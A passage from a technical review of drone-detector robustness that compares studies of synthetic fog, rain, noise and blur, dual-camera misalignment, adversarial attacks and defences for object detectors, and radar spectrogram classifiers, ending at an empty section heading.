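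Comparing results only at the heaviest fog level can also mislead. Levy Birkental and colleagues expected fog to hurt small drones most, but concluded that their results did not support this. At the heaviest level, the clear-trained detector had lost 96.0% of its mAP on small drones and 97.5% on large ones, which left mAP close to zero for every size group. At the lightest level, drones less than 50 pixels across lost 52% of their mAP, those from 50 to 90 pixels lost 36%, and larger ones lost 24%. Their expectation therefore seems right where the detector still works, although small drones make up only about a ninth of the labels. The results also provide little evidence about the tiny targets that matter at long range, because the test videos contain just two drones under 10 pixels and the median drone is 93 pixels across, or about 31 after the detector shrinks the frame to its working size.

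### Missed drones and loose boxes

By the third fog level, recall had fallen from 0.919 to 0.382. As the drone fades into the fog, the detector's features respond more weakly and its confidence drops below the threshold. In one example frame, the detector still found the drone at β = 0.05 and 0.06, with falling confidence, but missed it from 0.07 onwards.

Levy Birkental and colleagues report that the remaining detection boxes had an average overlap of about 0.75 with the true boxes at every fog level, and conclude that fog suppresses detections without displacing them. This may be because the fog formula fades a drone's edges but doesn't blur or move them, so an edge strong enough to detect is still in the right place.

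Some of that stability, however, comes from how they calculated the average, which includes only boxes that overlap the true box by at least 0.5. If fog pushes a box from 0.55 to 0.45, the box drops out and the average may even rise. Placement does seem to have suffered, because between clear air and β = 0.07 the lenient mAP@0.5 fell by 47% while the strict mAP fell by 67%. If the boxes had stayed equally tight, the two scores would probably have fallen by similar proportions. Pouladi and colleagues found the same gap in heavy fog and attributed it to poorer box placement. In both studies, missed drones were still a larger problem than poorly placed boxes.

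The two studies differ more on false alarms. Pouladi and colleagues found that precision fluctuated but stayed fairly high, while in the other study it fell sharply. For every 1,000 drones present, the clear-trained detector's precision and recall imply about 27 false alarms in clear air and 143 in fog at β = 0.07. The studies used different backgrounds, detectors and fog, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

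(A recall of 0.382 per frame doesn't mean that 62% of drones get past the camera, since a tracker has many frames in which to find each one.)

### What training on fog buys

The fog-aware detector did better than the clear-trained one at every fog level. The largest gain was at β = 0.09, where its mAP was 0.408 against the clear-trained detector's 0.088. At β = 0.10 it scored 0.365, about what the clear-trained detector scored at β = 0.05, so training on fog let the detector cope with roughly twice the fog density before its accuracy fell to the same level. Its accuracy still collapsed at the heaviest fog level, where it scored 0.093.

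In clear air it scored 0.515 instead of 0.567, a loss of 9.1%. Much of this loss comes from looser boxes, because the lenient mAP fell only from 0.956 to 0.938. Recall fell from 0.919 to 0.896, or 23 more missed drones per 1,000. Precision fell from 0.971 to 0.946, which implies that false alarms rose from about 27 to 51 per 1,000 drones. At an airport, where drones are rare, the extra false alarms may well matter more than the looser boxes.

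The gain is probably also somewhat overstated, because the fog-aware detector was trained and tested on the same ten fog levels, made by the same formula. It could have learned to handle this formula's pattern of fog, thick in the middle and thin at the edges, which real fog won't follow.

Another remedy is to remove the fog from the image before running the detector. Pouladi and colleagues compared this with training on foggy images, using several sizes of detector and the best of four restoration methods. Restoration helped detectors trained only on clear images, but it helped those trained on fog much less and sometimes made them worse. On the video mentioned above, the smallest detector, trained only on clear images, scored a MOTA of zero in the heaviest fog and 0.277 after restoration. With fog in half of its training images, it scored 0.566 without restoration. For the next size up,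 also trained with half of its images foggy, restoration lowered the score from 0.578 to 0.108. A restored image can look better to a person but still have altered edges or halos around a target of a few pixels.

Training on a range of fog densities seems to require less data than training on one. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to driving images and found that a training set of mixed densities did about as well as a single-density set a third larger. They recommend training on synthetic fog before training further on real fog, but nobody testing drone detectors has yet had many images of real fog.

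### Does artificial fog predict real fog?

The radial depth formula is the weakest part of the October benchmark, as Levy Birkental and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the centre of the image as farther away, which would make drones there look smaller, but the team checked all 280,067 labels and found that position explained less than 1% of the variation in size. Drones appear near the centre because an operator kept turning the camera towards them. The formula therefore puts the thickest fog on most of the drones, especially large ones, which cluster most tightly in the middle. Real fog instead hides distant drones, which already look small.

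To see whether this pattern caused the collapse, they also tested the clear-trained detector with uniform fog, setting *d* everywhere to its average over the image. The mAP fell from 0.492 at the lightest level to 0.114 at the heaviest. Scores were higher than with radial fog at every level, but the steep drop led them to conclude that the fog's density drives the loss.

The control test with uniform fog shows that a detector can fail badly without the radial pattern, but it is less convincing about where the failure begins. Uniform fog is much thinner than radial fog at the centre. At an average depth of about 20, it leaves roughly 36% of the contrast at the lightest level and 6% at the heaviest. The sharp drop at the onset also mostly disappears. Going from clear air to the lightest level accounted for about 17% of the total loss with uniform fog, compared with 36% with radial fog. The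 uniform test used only one training run.

The benchmark also simplifies the veil's brightness, fixing it at mid-grey for both day and night videos, although mid-grey is far brighter than a night scene. When Levy Birkental and colleagues tried darker and brighter veils, the brighter ones lowered both detectors' scores, but the fog-aware detector stayed ahead in every case. They didn't report day and night results separately.

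The depth that Pouladi and colleagues estimated from the image at least follows the shape of the scene, but it gives only relative distances, so β controls the density of the simulated fog without having physical units. Neither study tested real fog, and their results can't be used to determine the visibility in metres at which the detectors fail.

Evidence from driving suggests caution in using artificial corruptions to predict performance in real bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial test predicts exactly how the models compare in the real conditions. Averaged over 15 corruptions,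 the correlation was 0.759. For snow alone it was 0.867, even though the artificial snow looked quite unlike real snow. For fog it was only 0.349, so artificial fog accounted for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680.

That study used a general-purpose fog filter instead of a depth formula, and street scenes instead of skies, so its correlation for fog may not apply to drone detectors. It does show that looking realistic doesn't make a simulated corruption a good proxy for real conditions, and that a good average across corruptions can hide a poor proxy among them. Until someone records drones in real fog, it seems safest to use the artificial fog curves to compare versions of a detector under the same simulated fog, and not to rely on them to predict performance in real fog.

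### Rain, noise and motion blur

The best-known earlier comparison is by Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*. They trained five detectors on 9,725 images of drones against complex backgrounds, then drew rain on the test images, added random noise, or smeared them to imitate motion, each at three strengths. YOLOv5m, the same detector as in the fog benchmark, scored an mAP of 0.956 on clean images at an overlap of 0.5. Its other scores were as follows:

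| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe | Severe, after training on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.668 | 0.651 | 0.479 | 0.833 |
| Noise | 0.646 | 0.552 | 0.455 | 0.848 |
| Motion blur | 0.934 | 0.656 | 0.219 | 0.668 |

The curves have very different shapes. Drizzle cost the detector 29 points and heavy rain hardly any more, whereas mild blur did almost no harm and severe blur was the worst condition of all. Names such as "mild" and "severe" clearly don't mean the same thing for two corruptions. (The abstract gives the drops under severe rain, noise and blur as 50.62, 52.40 and 77.0 "points". These are roughly the percentage losses. In points, the drops are 47.7, 50.1 and 73.7.)

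Levy Birkental and colleagues compare their results with these and conclude that fog harms detection more than torrential rain or severe blur, since their heaviest fog level cut the same type of detector's score from 0.956 to 0.048. But the comparison depends on how severe each team made its conditions. At the lightest fog level the score was 0.819, well above the score in drizzle. The two studies also used different training and test images. A fair ranking of weather conditions would require matching physical severities, such as fog and rain that each reduce visibility to one kilometre, which neither study has.

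The evidence that training on corrupted images helps is stronger, because each team compared two versions of the same detector on the same images. Munir and colleagues added rainy, noisy and blurred copies to the training set and gained between 35 and 45 points under the severe conditions, while losing one point on clean images. The loss was also small for the fog-aware detector, whose lenient mAP fell by 1.8 points in clear air. In both studies, the same programs generated the corruptions for training and testing.

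The detectors' ranking on clean images didn't always hold when the images were degraded. Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, scored only 0.824 on clean images but was slightly ahead of YOLOv5m in mild noise. In torrential rain, YOLO-NAS scored 0.509 and YOLOv5m scored 0.479. Buyers who expect to use a detector in rain therefore need test results for those conditions.

These results are from 2024, and the detectors are older. *YOLO-RAW* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later detector for bad weather and reports that it does better than comparable models on the same three kinds of corruption. Real weather also combines corruptions, since a camera in a storm is exposed to rain, wind shake and poor light together. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) applied 18 corruptions, including combinations, to video for aerial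 tracking and found that combinations harmed tracking more. Although that work isn't about detecting drones from the ground, it is a reason to treat tests of one corruption at a time as optimistic.

### Two cameras, one of them degraded

Testing whether an infrared camera can make up for a visible-light one in bad conditions, or the reverse, requires corrupting the two images separately. Raghavan and colleagues built AVID and AVID-C for this purpose in October 2026. AVID contains 32,040 pairs of visible and infrared frames from 115 videos, with 35,952 labelled targets, 20,481 of them drones and the rest birds. The targets are much smaller than those in the fog benchmark. About 68% are between 8 and 16 pixels across, in frames of 320 × 256 pixels.

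AVID-C degrades images with three kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, uneven lighting or camera shake, each at five severities. Testers can apply these to the visible image, the infrared image or both, for a total of 105 conditions. It does not include fog or rain. The severities suit tiny targets, because the effect of a corruption depends on the size of the object. The strongest motion blur smears each point over 25 pixels, which is wider than most of the targets but would only soften the edges of a 93-pixel drone. Even at the lowest severity, the added random noise is about 17 times the noise that Raghavan and colleagues estimated in the original visible images and 8 times that in the infrared ones.

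Misalignment is a further problem for systems with two cameras. The cameras look through separate lenses from slightly different positions, so the same drone can appear at different coordinates in the two frames. A shift of a few pixels matters more for a small target, so Raghavan and colleagues divide the shift by the target's size. In the 264 sampled pairs for which they could do this, the shift exceeded half the target's width in 26.1% of cases and its full width in 16.3%.

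If a square box moves sideways by a fraction *x* of its width, the IoU between the old and new positions is (1 − *x*) / (1 + *x*). This falls to 0.5 when *x* is one third, and to zero when *x* is 1. If a system found the drone perfectly in the infrared image and copied the box to the visible one, the copied box would fall below the usual pass mark of 0.5 in about a quarter of these pairs, and could miss the drone entirely in about one in six. The true figures may differ somewhat, because the estimate assumes a single shift for the whole frame and cannot detect shifts of more than 12 pixels in either direction.

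Misalignment affects other datasets too, including Anti-UAV300, whose two cameras also have different resolutions. For this dataset, *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* describes a system that doesn't merge boxes. In each frame, it chooses the box from whichever camera gives the less uncertain estimate of the drone's position.

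For AVID-C, Raghavan and colleagues recalculated the upper bound on bird-drone classification error that they had used for clean images, but did not run a detector. A bound of 0.5 means that the classes may be indistinguishable. On a sample of 1,500 targets, the strongest speckle noise raised the bound from 0.148 to 0.375 for visible images and from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. Under the strongest out-of-focus blur, the bound was higher for infrared (0.204) than for visible images (0.186), so neither camera is more robust in general. Mild blur lowered the bound for visible images, perhaps by smoothing away irrelevant detail, so a higher severity setting does not always make the task harder. Raghavan and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a separate curve for each corruption and each affected camera, not just an average.

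These figures are calculated from a crop around each labelled target, reduced to eight numbers. Because the target's location is already known, they do not measure a detector's accuracy. They cannot capture the main failure in both fog studies, in which a drone fades into the background and never triggers a detection.

The apparent benefit of a second camera also depends heavily on the method. On clean images, the bound was 0.148 for the visible camera alone and 0.046 for both cameras, using eight numbers from each. When Raghavan and colleagues kept the total at eight by using four numbers from each camera, the bound was 0.140. Duplicating the visible camera's eight numbers, which adds no information, lowered its bound to 0.127. Most of the threefold improvement therefore came from using more numbers.

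An actual detector's gain fell in between. On Anti-UAV300, the system that chooses between cameras scored 0.670 for accuracy with both, 0.604 with infrared alone and 0.598 with visible light alone. This is a real but modest gain on mostly clear footage. AVID-C is designed to test how much of that gain would remain if one camera were noisy or blurred, but its makers have left the detector tests to others.

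## Worst-case changes to images

The noise in AVID-C is random, so it does not target what any particular detector relies on. An adversarial perturbation may be no larger, but a program chooses it to damage one model's output as much as possible. Random tests easily miss this kind of weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a search aimed at it may find it quickly.

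### The largest error within a budget

Write *x* for an image, *y* for the correct answer and θ for the numbers that a model learned in training. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The worst-case perturbation δ is the solution to this problem:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, θ, *y*), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 10 grey levels, a pixel value of 120 can become any value from 110 to 130. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the program could replace the whole picture with one of empty sky.

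Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a large neural network in reasonable time, so testers run a search and report the worst change it finds. The true worst case may be worse. A good score under attack can therefore mean that the detector is robust or that the search was poor.

Suppose a classifier takes three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and calculates *s* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃. It outputs "drone" if *s* is above zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), *s* is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is "drone". If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, *s* falls the most when the two pixels with positive weights are darkened by 0.1 and the one with the negative weight is brightened by 0.1. The image becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), *s* becomes 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, and the classifier no longer outputs "drone".

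Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the answer. The next worst leaves *s* at 0.1. The gap between the worst change and a random one widens with more inputs. If a linear model has *n* inputs with weights of equal size *w*, moving each input by ε shifts the score by ε*nw* in the worst case, but typically by about ε√*n* · *w* if the directions are random. The worst-case shift is therefore about √*n* times larger, or 640 times for a grey image of 640 × 640 pixels.

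### One step or many

A neural network isn't linear, but for a very small change it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, gives the direction and rate at which the loss responds to each pixel, much as the weights do in the toy example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

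For the toy classifier this gives exactly the change worked out above. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can end up in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recalculates the gradient each time, and returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its limit:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

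Extra steps make a gradient attack much more damaging. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the detector Faster R-CNN on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Random noise of up to 10 levels per pixel reduced the detector's mAP by 6%. A gradient attack with the same limit reduced it by 17% after one step and 56% after ten.

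Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone, which its inventors never meant as a strong test. They also recommend checking that a multi-step attack does more damage than a single-step one. If it doesn't, the test is probably flawed.

Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025) ran into this problem in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*. They tested 42 versions of YOLO on 5,000 COCO photographs, and at the largest budget PGD did less damage than FGSM to every version. One likely reason is that the step size was at least as large as the whole budget in every test, so PGD could not make small corrections. They also assumed an attacker who can't see inside the detector, which weakens any gradient method. The small losses they report, at most about 12 points of mAP, are therefore poor evidence that YOLO is robust.

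Their conclusion that the YOLOX family is the most robust has another weakness. They resized every image before attacking it, and resizing alone cut the mAP of the largest YOLOX from 51.1 to 35.4. FGSM at the largest budget then lowered it by another 4.3 points. The same attack lowered the mAP of the largest YOLOv11 by 6.5 points, from 51.6. Both models lost about 12 to 13% of their pre-attack score, and YOLOv11 still scored far higher under attack.

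### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A result under attack is meaningful only for a stated threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. The attacker may want the detector to miss an object, detect one that isn't there, or give one the wrong label. At an airport, these errors could be a missed drone, a false alarm and a drone labelled "bird". The attacker may also want to slow the detector down. Many detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes and then delete the duplicates, and an attack that adds many false boxes can make this step take longer.

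Testers usually distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. With full access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate its gradients. With a substitute model, the attacker optimises the change against a similar detector and hopes it transfers to the target. With queries only, the attacker submits images and learns from the detector's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues limited every attack to ten queries or steps, and objected that some studies allow 5,000 to 100,000, which the system's owner might well notice.

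Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with substitute models, which a manufacturer might do because outsiders may never get hold of an airport's detector. Their advice follows the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if the opponent knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests that a convincing threat model grants the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training method and the ability to query it.

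Nguyen and colleagues' results show how misleading a test with substitutes can be. They optimised changes to 500 photographs against each of seven detectors in turn, and tested all seven on each set of changes. One version of YOLOv3 lost 43% of its mAP when the changes were optimised against it, the largest loss of the seven detectors. It lost only 4% on average when they were optimised against one of the other six, which was the smallest loss. A buyer who compared only the results with substitutes would therefore choose the detector that was easiest to fool with full access. DETR, a newer design, lost about 8% in both cases.

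An attack can fail to transfer even between two implementations of the same design. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested an older attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. The attack reduced mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on the implementation it was written for, but the same altered images only reduced the other's mAP from 75.8% to 59.5%. The second implementation was not really protected, since an attacker with access to it could have optimised the images against it.

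### When a detector is only partly wrong

Attack success is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, where it is the share of wrong answers under attack. A detector can put a box in the right place with the wrong label, or give the right label with too little confidence to trigger an alarm. Researchers have defined attack success in many ways. Some count an attack as successful only if every box in the image disappears, while others require only that one object take on the wrong label the attacker chose. Nguyen and colleagues left the measure out because its definition varies.

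Winter and colleagues use two scores to separate location errors from labeling errors. The first, APloc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label doesn't lower the score. The second, the classification success ratio (CSR), is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. An attack that aims to change labels mostly left YOLOv3's boxes in place but gave them the wrong labels, cutting CSR by 51% but APloc by only 20%.

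Another attack, OSFD, disrupts the features that a detector extracts from the image, without aiming for a particular error. It cut APloc from 79.6% to 5.2% and CSR from 85.8% to 25.6%. YOLOv3 could still find and name about a quarter of the objects, but it also produced many false boxes, which lower APloc but don't affect CSR.

The two scores don't separate the errors completely. A vanished object also lowers CSR, because the detector can't label an object it hasn't found. For a drone detector with only one class, APloc is the same as average precision and CSR is the same as recall. The scores become more useful if birds are a separate class.

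A detector's confidence can fall sharply while both location and label remain correct. In *ARMOR*, a study of detecting cars from above, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) pasted an optimised pattern onto the cars in test images. A standard detector's average confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.14, well below the usual alarm threshold of 0.50, but its average precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. Average precision reflects only the ranking of detections, and most of the cars still ranked above the false alarms. But an operator with the threshold at 0.50 would have seen few of them. A test report therefore needs recall at the threshold the customer will use, alongside average precision.

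### Why ten pixels change the budget

Budgets rest on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer unchanged. A shift of 10 levels per pixel is harmless for a person who fills half a photograph, but it could erase a drone that fog has faded until it is only 11 levels darker than the sky. If the program brightens the drone by 10 levels and darkens the sky by 1, the two match and there is no drone left in the image to find. Scoring that as a detector's mistake would be as unfair as testing it in the heaviest artificial fog.

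Budgets that apply to the whole image are even less suitable. A common one limits the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Erasing a 10 × 10 pixel drone that differs from the sky by 100 levels gives an L2 norm of √(100 × 100²), or 1,000. Changing every pixel of a 1,920 × 1,080 grey frame by one level gives 1,440. A budget that allows this seemingly invisible change is therefore large enough to erase the drone.

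Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them and matches human judgement better. A higher score means a more visible change. OSFD changed no pixel by more than 7 levels, the smallest maximum in their benchmark, but scored 0.19 on LPIPS, while an attack with a maximum of 10 levels scored 0.11. They were right to distrust the maximum as a measure of visibility. But LPIPS also describes the whole image, and a ten-pixel drone covers about 0.005% of a full-size frame. For drones, it would make more sense to measure the change around the target and state the budget as a share of the target's contrast.

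Image size matters too, because detectors usually shrink a camera's frames before analysing them. Winter and colleagues tested an attack on DETR that had full access to the detector and a budget of 30 levels. DETR's mAP was about 80% on clean images and 13.2% on the altered images before they were resized. It was 66.6% after the altered images were resized to their original dimensions. The damage depended on fine detail that resizing destroyed, so testers should report whether they altered the camera's frame or the smaller image that the detector received.

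Small objects seem to be easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested a range of detectors on one set of altered photographs and sorted the losses by object size. A version of Faster R-CNN that was not used to make the attack lost 27% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 14% on those larger than 96 × 96. Grounding DINO, a much newer detector, lost 12% and 1.5%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) found a similar bias in models that label every pixel of an image, where small objects were often easy to attack even when large ones were robust.

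This evidence has gaps. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of random noise but didn't break it down by object size, so small objects may be more sensitive to any disturbance, not just adversarial attacks. Apostolidis and Papakostas found that FGSM reduced detection of small objects the most in three of five YOLO families, but PGD reduced detection of medium-sized objects the most in four of the five. A ten-pixel drone is also far smaller than most of the objects these studies call small.

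### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Winter and colleagues built their benchmark because published attacks used different photographs, detectors and budgets, so they were almost impossible to compare. Even ε had no fixed meaning, since some methods apply it to the finished image and others to each step. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on VOC2007, a second collection of everyday photographs, using four attacks that alter the whole image digitally. Two of these change labels, one creates false objects, and the fourth, OSFD, causes errors of any kind.

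The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. EBAD is one of the label-changing attacks, and the version used here targets YOLOv3. Each OSFD column is labelled with the detector that the program optimised the images against.

| Detector | Clean mAP | EBAD | OSFD, from YOLOv3 | OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | OSFD, from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
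| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR (part transformer) | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (part transformer) | 86.9 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO (transformer) | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

A transformer is a network that relates each part of an image to every other part, while older convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors, but the table supports this for DINO and not for transformers in general. DETR, which passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, lost about 90% of its mAP to every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN, whose first stage is a transformer, lost at least 78%.

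DINO's advantage may not come from its design either, because it is also the most accurate detector on clean images and no attack in the benchmark was optimised against it. The attack that did the most damage to DINO was optimised against Mask R-CNN, the only source model whose first stage is the same type of transformer as DINO's. (Winter and colleagues' text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3%, but their results include the 40.2% in the last column.) A substitute model more similar to DINO might produce a more damaging attack, and full access to DINO probably would, given how far DETR fell in the resizing test. Nguyen and colleagues also found that newer detectors resisted transferred attacks better, and that optimising against four substitutes instead of two increased the damage.

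The benchmark omits attacks designed to hide objects from the detector, because no recent one had public code. This is the most serious gap for drone detection, since a missed drone is the error that endangers aircraft. OSFD also suppresses detections, so its results give some indication of the risk, but a dedicated attack might hide more objects with the same budget.

### Training on attacked images

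The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In its full form, the developer makes new attacks throughout training so that they target the model's current weaknesses. Winter and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, preparing attacked copies of the VOC2007 training photographs in advance and then continuing to train YOLOv3 on them.

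The table gives the resulting mAP. The mixed set contained 75% OSFD images and 25% EBAD images at a strong setting of 50 levels. It did not include CAA, the other label-changing attack.

| Further training | Clean images | OSFD | EBAD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
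| Mix | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 |

Detectors trained on one attack remained vulnerable to the other. Training on a mix of both nearly matched the better single-attack detector against each attack and beat both detectors against CAA, but lowered the score on clean images by 2.8 points. Winter and colleagues attribute these results to the attacks' different aims: one disrupts both boxes and labels, while the other mainly changes labels. Further training on clean photographs also helped a little, presumably because it adapted the detector to the kind of picture used in the test. This fits with how much the choice of footage mattered in the drone datasets.

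These gains are probably too optimistic. Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against the same set of attacks as before, and don't describe making new ones against each retrained detector. Some of the scores suggest that the attacks weren't tailored to the retrained detectors. For example, the detector trained on EBAD scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images altered by a mild version of EBAD. A true worst-case search could never raise the score, because it can always leave the image unchanged. The results show convincingly that the detectors learned to cope with these kinds of altered image, but not how they would fare against an attacker who adapts to the new training.

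Winter and colleagues also tried mixing clean images in with the attacked ones and concluded that this wasn't worthwhile. When they cut the share of training images that came from CAA from 100% to 25%, the detector gained 2 points on clean images but lost 30 against OSFD. Their advice makes sense if attacks are common. At an airport where attacks are rare and false alarms are expensive, even a small loss on clean images could do more harm than the defence prevents. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about defences in general.

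### ARMOR and the shortage of images

Adversarial training needs many labelled images, and a new camera site may have only a few hundred. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published ARMOR, which they designed for this situation. Their main test used 843 overhead images of a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The attacker tries to make the detector miss a car and may change only a patch on the car's roof. The digital tests pasted the patch into the image, and using a physical patch raises separate questions.

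ARMOR trains an existing car detector in three phases. The first is ordinary training on images from the site. In the second, the program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and places a patch of random pixels on each car, so that the detector has to rely on the car itself, even when part of it is covered. The third phase adds the original images back. Without it, the detector learns to label anything that isn't black as a car. In tests, average precision on clean images dropped to 0.64 after the second phase and returned to 1.00 after the third.

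The method uses random patches instead of the optimised ones used in ordinary adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues also tried on their small dataset and found unstable. It needs no labels beyond the bounding boxes that a detector's developers already have.

| Test images | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch optimised against the original detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
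| Patch optimised with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The best of the other defences scored 0.48 in the second test and 0.30 in the third. To test the ones that process the image before or during detection, Wang and colleagues reused the patch made against ordinary training instead of optimising a new one. A patch optimised against each of these defences might have lowered their scores further, so the results may understate ARMOR's lead.

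ARMOR's average confidence of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so some cars presumably fell below the threshold of 0.50 and would not have been detected. Wang and colleagues tried other ways of optimising the patch, and the most damaging reduced ARMOR's average to 0.48. All 63 test images came from the same video feed as the training images, so the test is fair for a fixed camera but weak evidence for a new site. A second experiment, with images from a drone flying over a car park, gave a similar result. When the attacker knew the defence, ARMOR's confidence was 0.71 and the ordinary detector's was 0.43.

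ARMOR did worse on clean images with motion blur, where its confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR depends so heavily on an object's appearance that it performs worse when blur changes that appearance. This could be a serious drawback for detecting drones, which move fast and occupy few pixels.

### From photographs to the sky

None of these detectors was tested on drones. COCO and VOC2007 contain everyday objects, many of them large, and ARMOR's images show cars from above. Levy Birkental and colleagues likewise point out that a large benchmark of hazy images taken by drones looking down doesn't measure how well a camera on the ground detects drones in fog.

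Drones are probably more vulnerable in some ways, because they are smaller than most objects in these photographs and have less contrast in haze or at long range. Other differences may help the detector. CAA partly exploits which objects tend to appear together, such as a plate and a fork, and a lone drone in an empty sky provides little of that context. A real system also has a tracker, while all these tests score single images.

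It is hard to guess whether ARMOR would help or hurt a drone detector. Blacking out the background might stop the detector from relying on rooftops or on text written over the picture, but it would also remove the sky around a ten-pixel drone, which is part of the evidence that the drone is there. A patch of random pixels could cover most of a drone that small and leave the detector little to learn from. Someone would have to test the method with patches scaled to the size of the drone.

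The attacks on whole images also assume that the attacker can alter the data between the camera and the detector. At an airport that would require breaking into the video system, and an intruder who got that far could just freeze the picture. These tests are therefore mainly useful for showing how fragile a camera system's decisions are. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails under small digital changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, but that a model which passes may still fail under them.

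## Robustness tests of radar classifiers

Researchers can attack a radar classifier with the same programs they use on photographs, because designers usually turn the echo into an image before passing it to a neural network. This image is a spectrogram, on which drones and birds look very different. But the pixels of a spectrogram depend on one another, so a program that changes them freely can create an image that no echo could produce.

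### How an echo becomes an image

A radar sends out thousands of pulses a second and sorts the returning energy by delay, which corresponds to distance. The processor then selects the target's distance and records the echo from there for each pulse. Each value *x*(*n*) is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of the echo from pulse *n*, where phase is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. A moving target changes the phase steadily from one pulse to the next, and the rate of change is the Doppler shift.

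The processor cuts the series into short stretches and applies a Fourier transform to each one, which measures how much of every frequency the stretch contains:

*X*(*m*, *f*) = Σ *x*(*n*) · *w*(*n* − *mH*) · e^(−2πi*fn*)

The window *w* selects the stretch and fades out its ends, and *H* is the number of pulses between the start of one stretch and the next. Stretch *m* supplies column *m* of the spectrogram, and the brightness of each pixel is usually |*X*|² in decibels. Dale, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *SNR-dependent drone classification using convolutional neural networks*, used 2,048 pulses per column, about a quarter of a second, and joined 40 columns into an 11-second image. They then fine-tuned AlexNet, a network pretrained on 1.2 million photographs, to tell drones from birds in these images.

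The stretches often overlap. If each one covers 64 pulses and shares 48 of them with the next, a new column starts every 16 pulses and each pulse contributes to four columns. The transform then turns *N* measurements into about 4*N* pixel values, which cannot all vary independently. An attacker cannot change just one pixel, because altering the echo during one column's 64 pulses also alters the neighbouring columns, which share most of those pulses. Projected gradient descent adjusts every pixel separately, so its result will almost never match a real signal.

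Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) add in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* that the long processing chain of a real radar makes attacks on its data hard to carry out. An outsider would have to send false echoes that survive the whole chain. As with cameras, a low score under an image attack therefore mainly shows that the classifier is fragile.

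### From 0.89 to zero, on people

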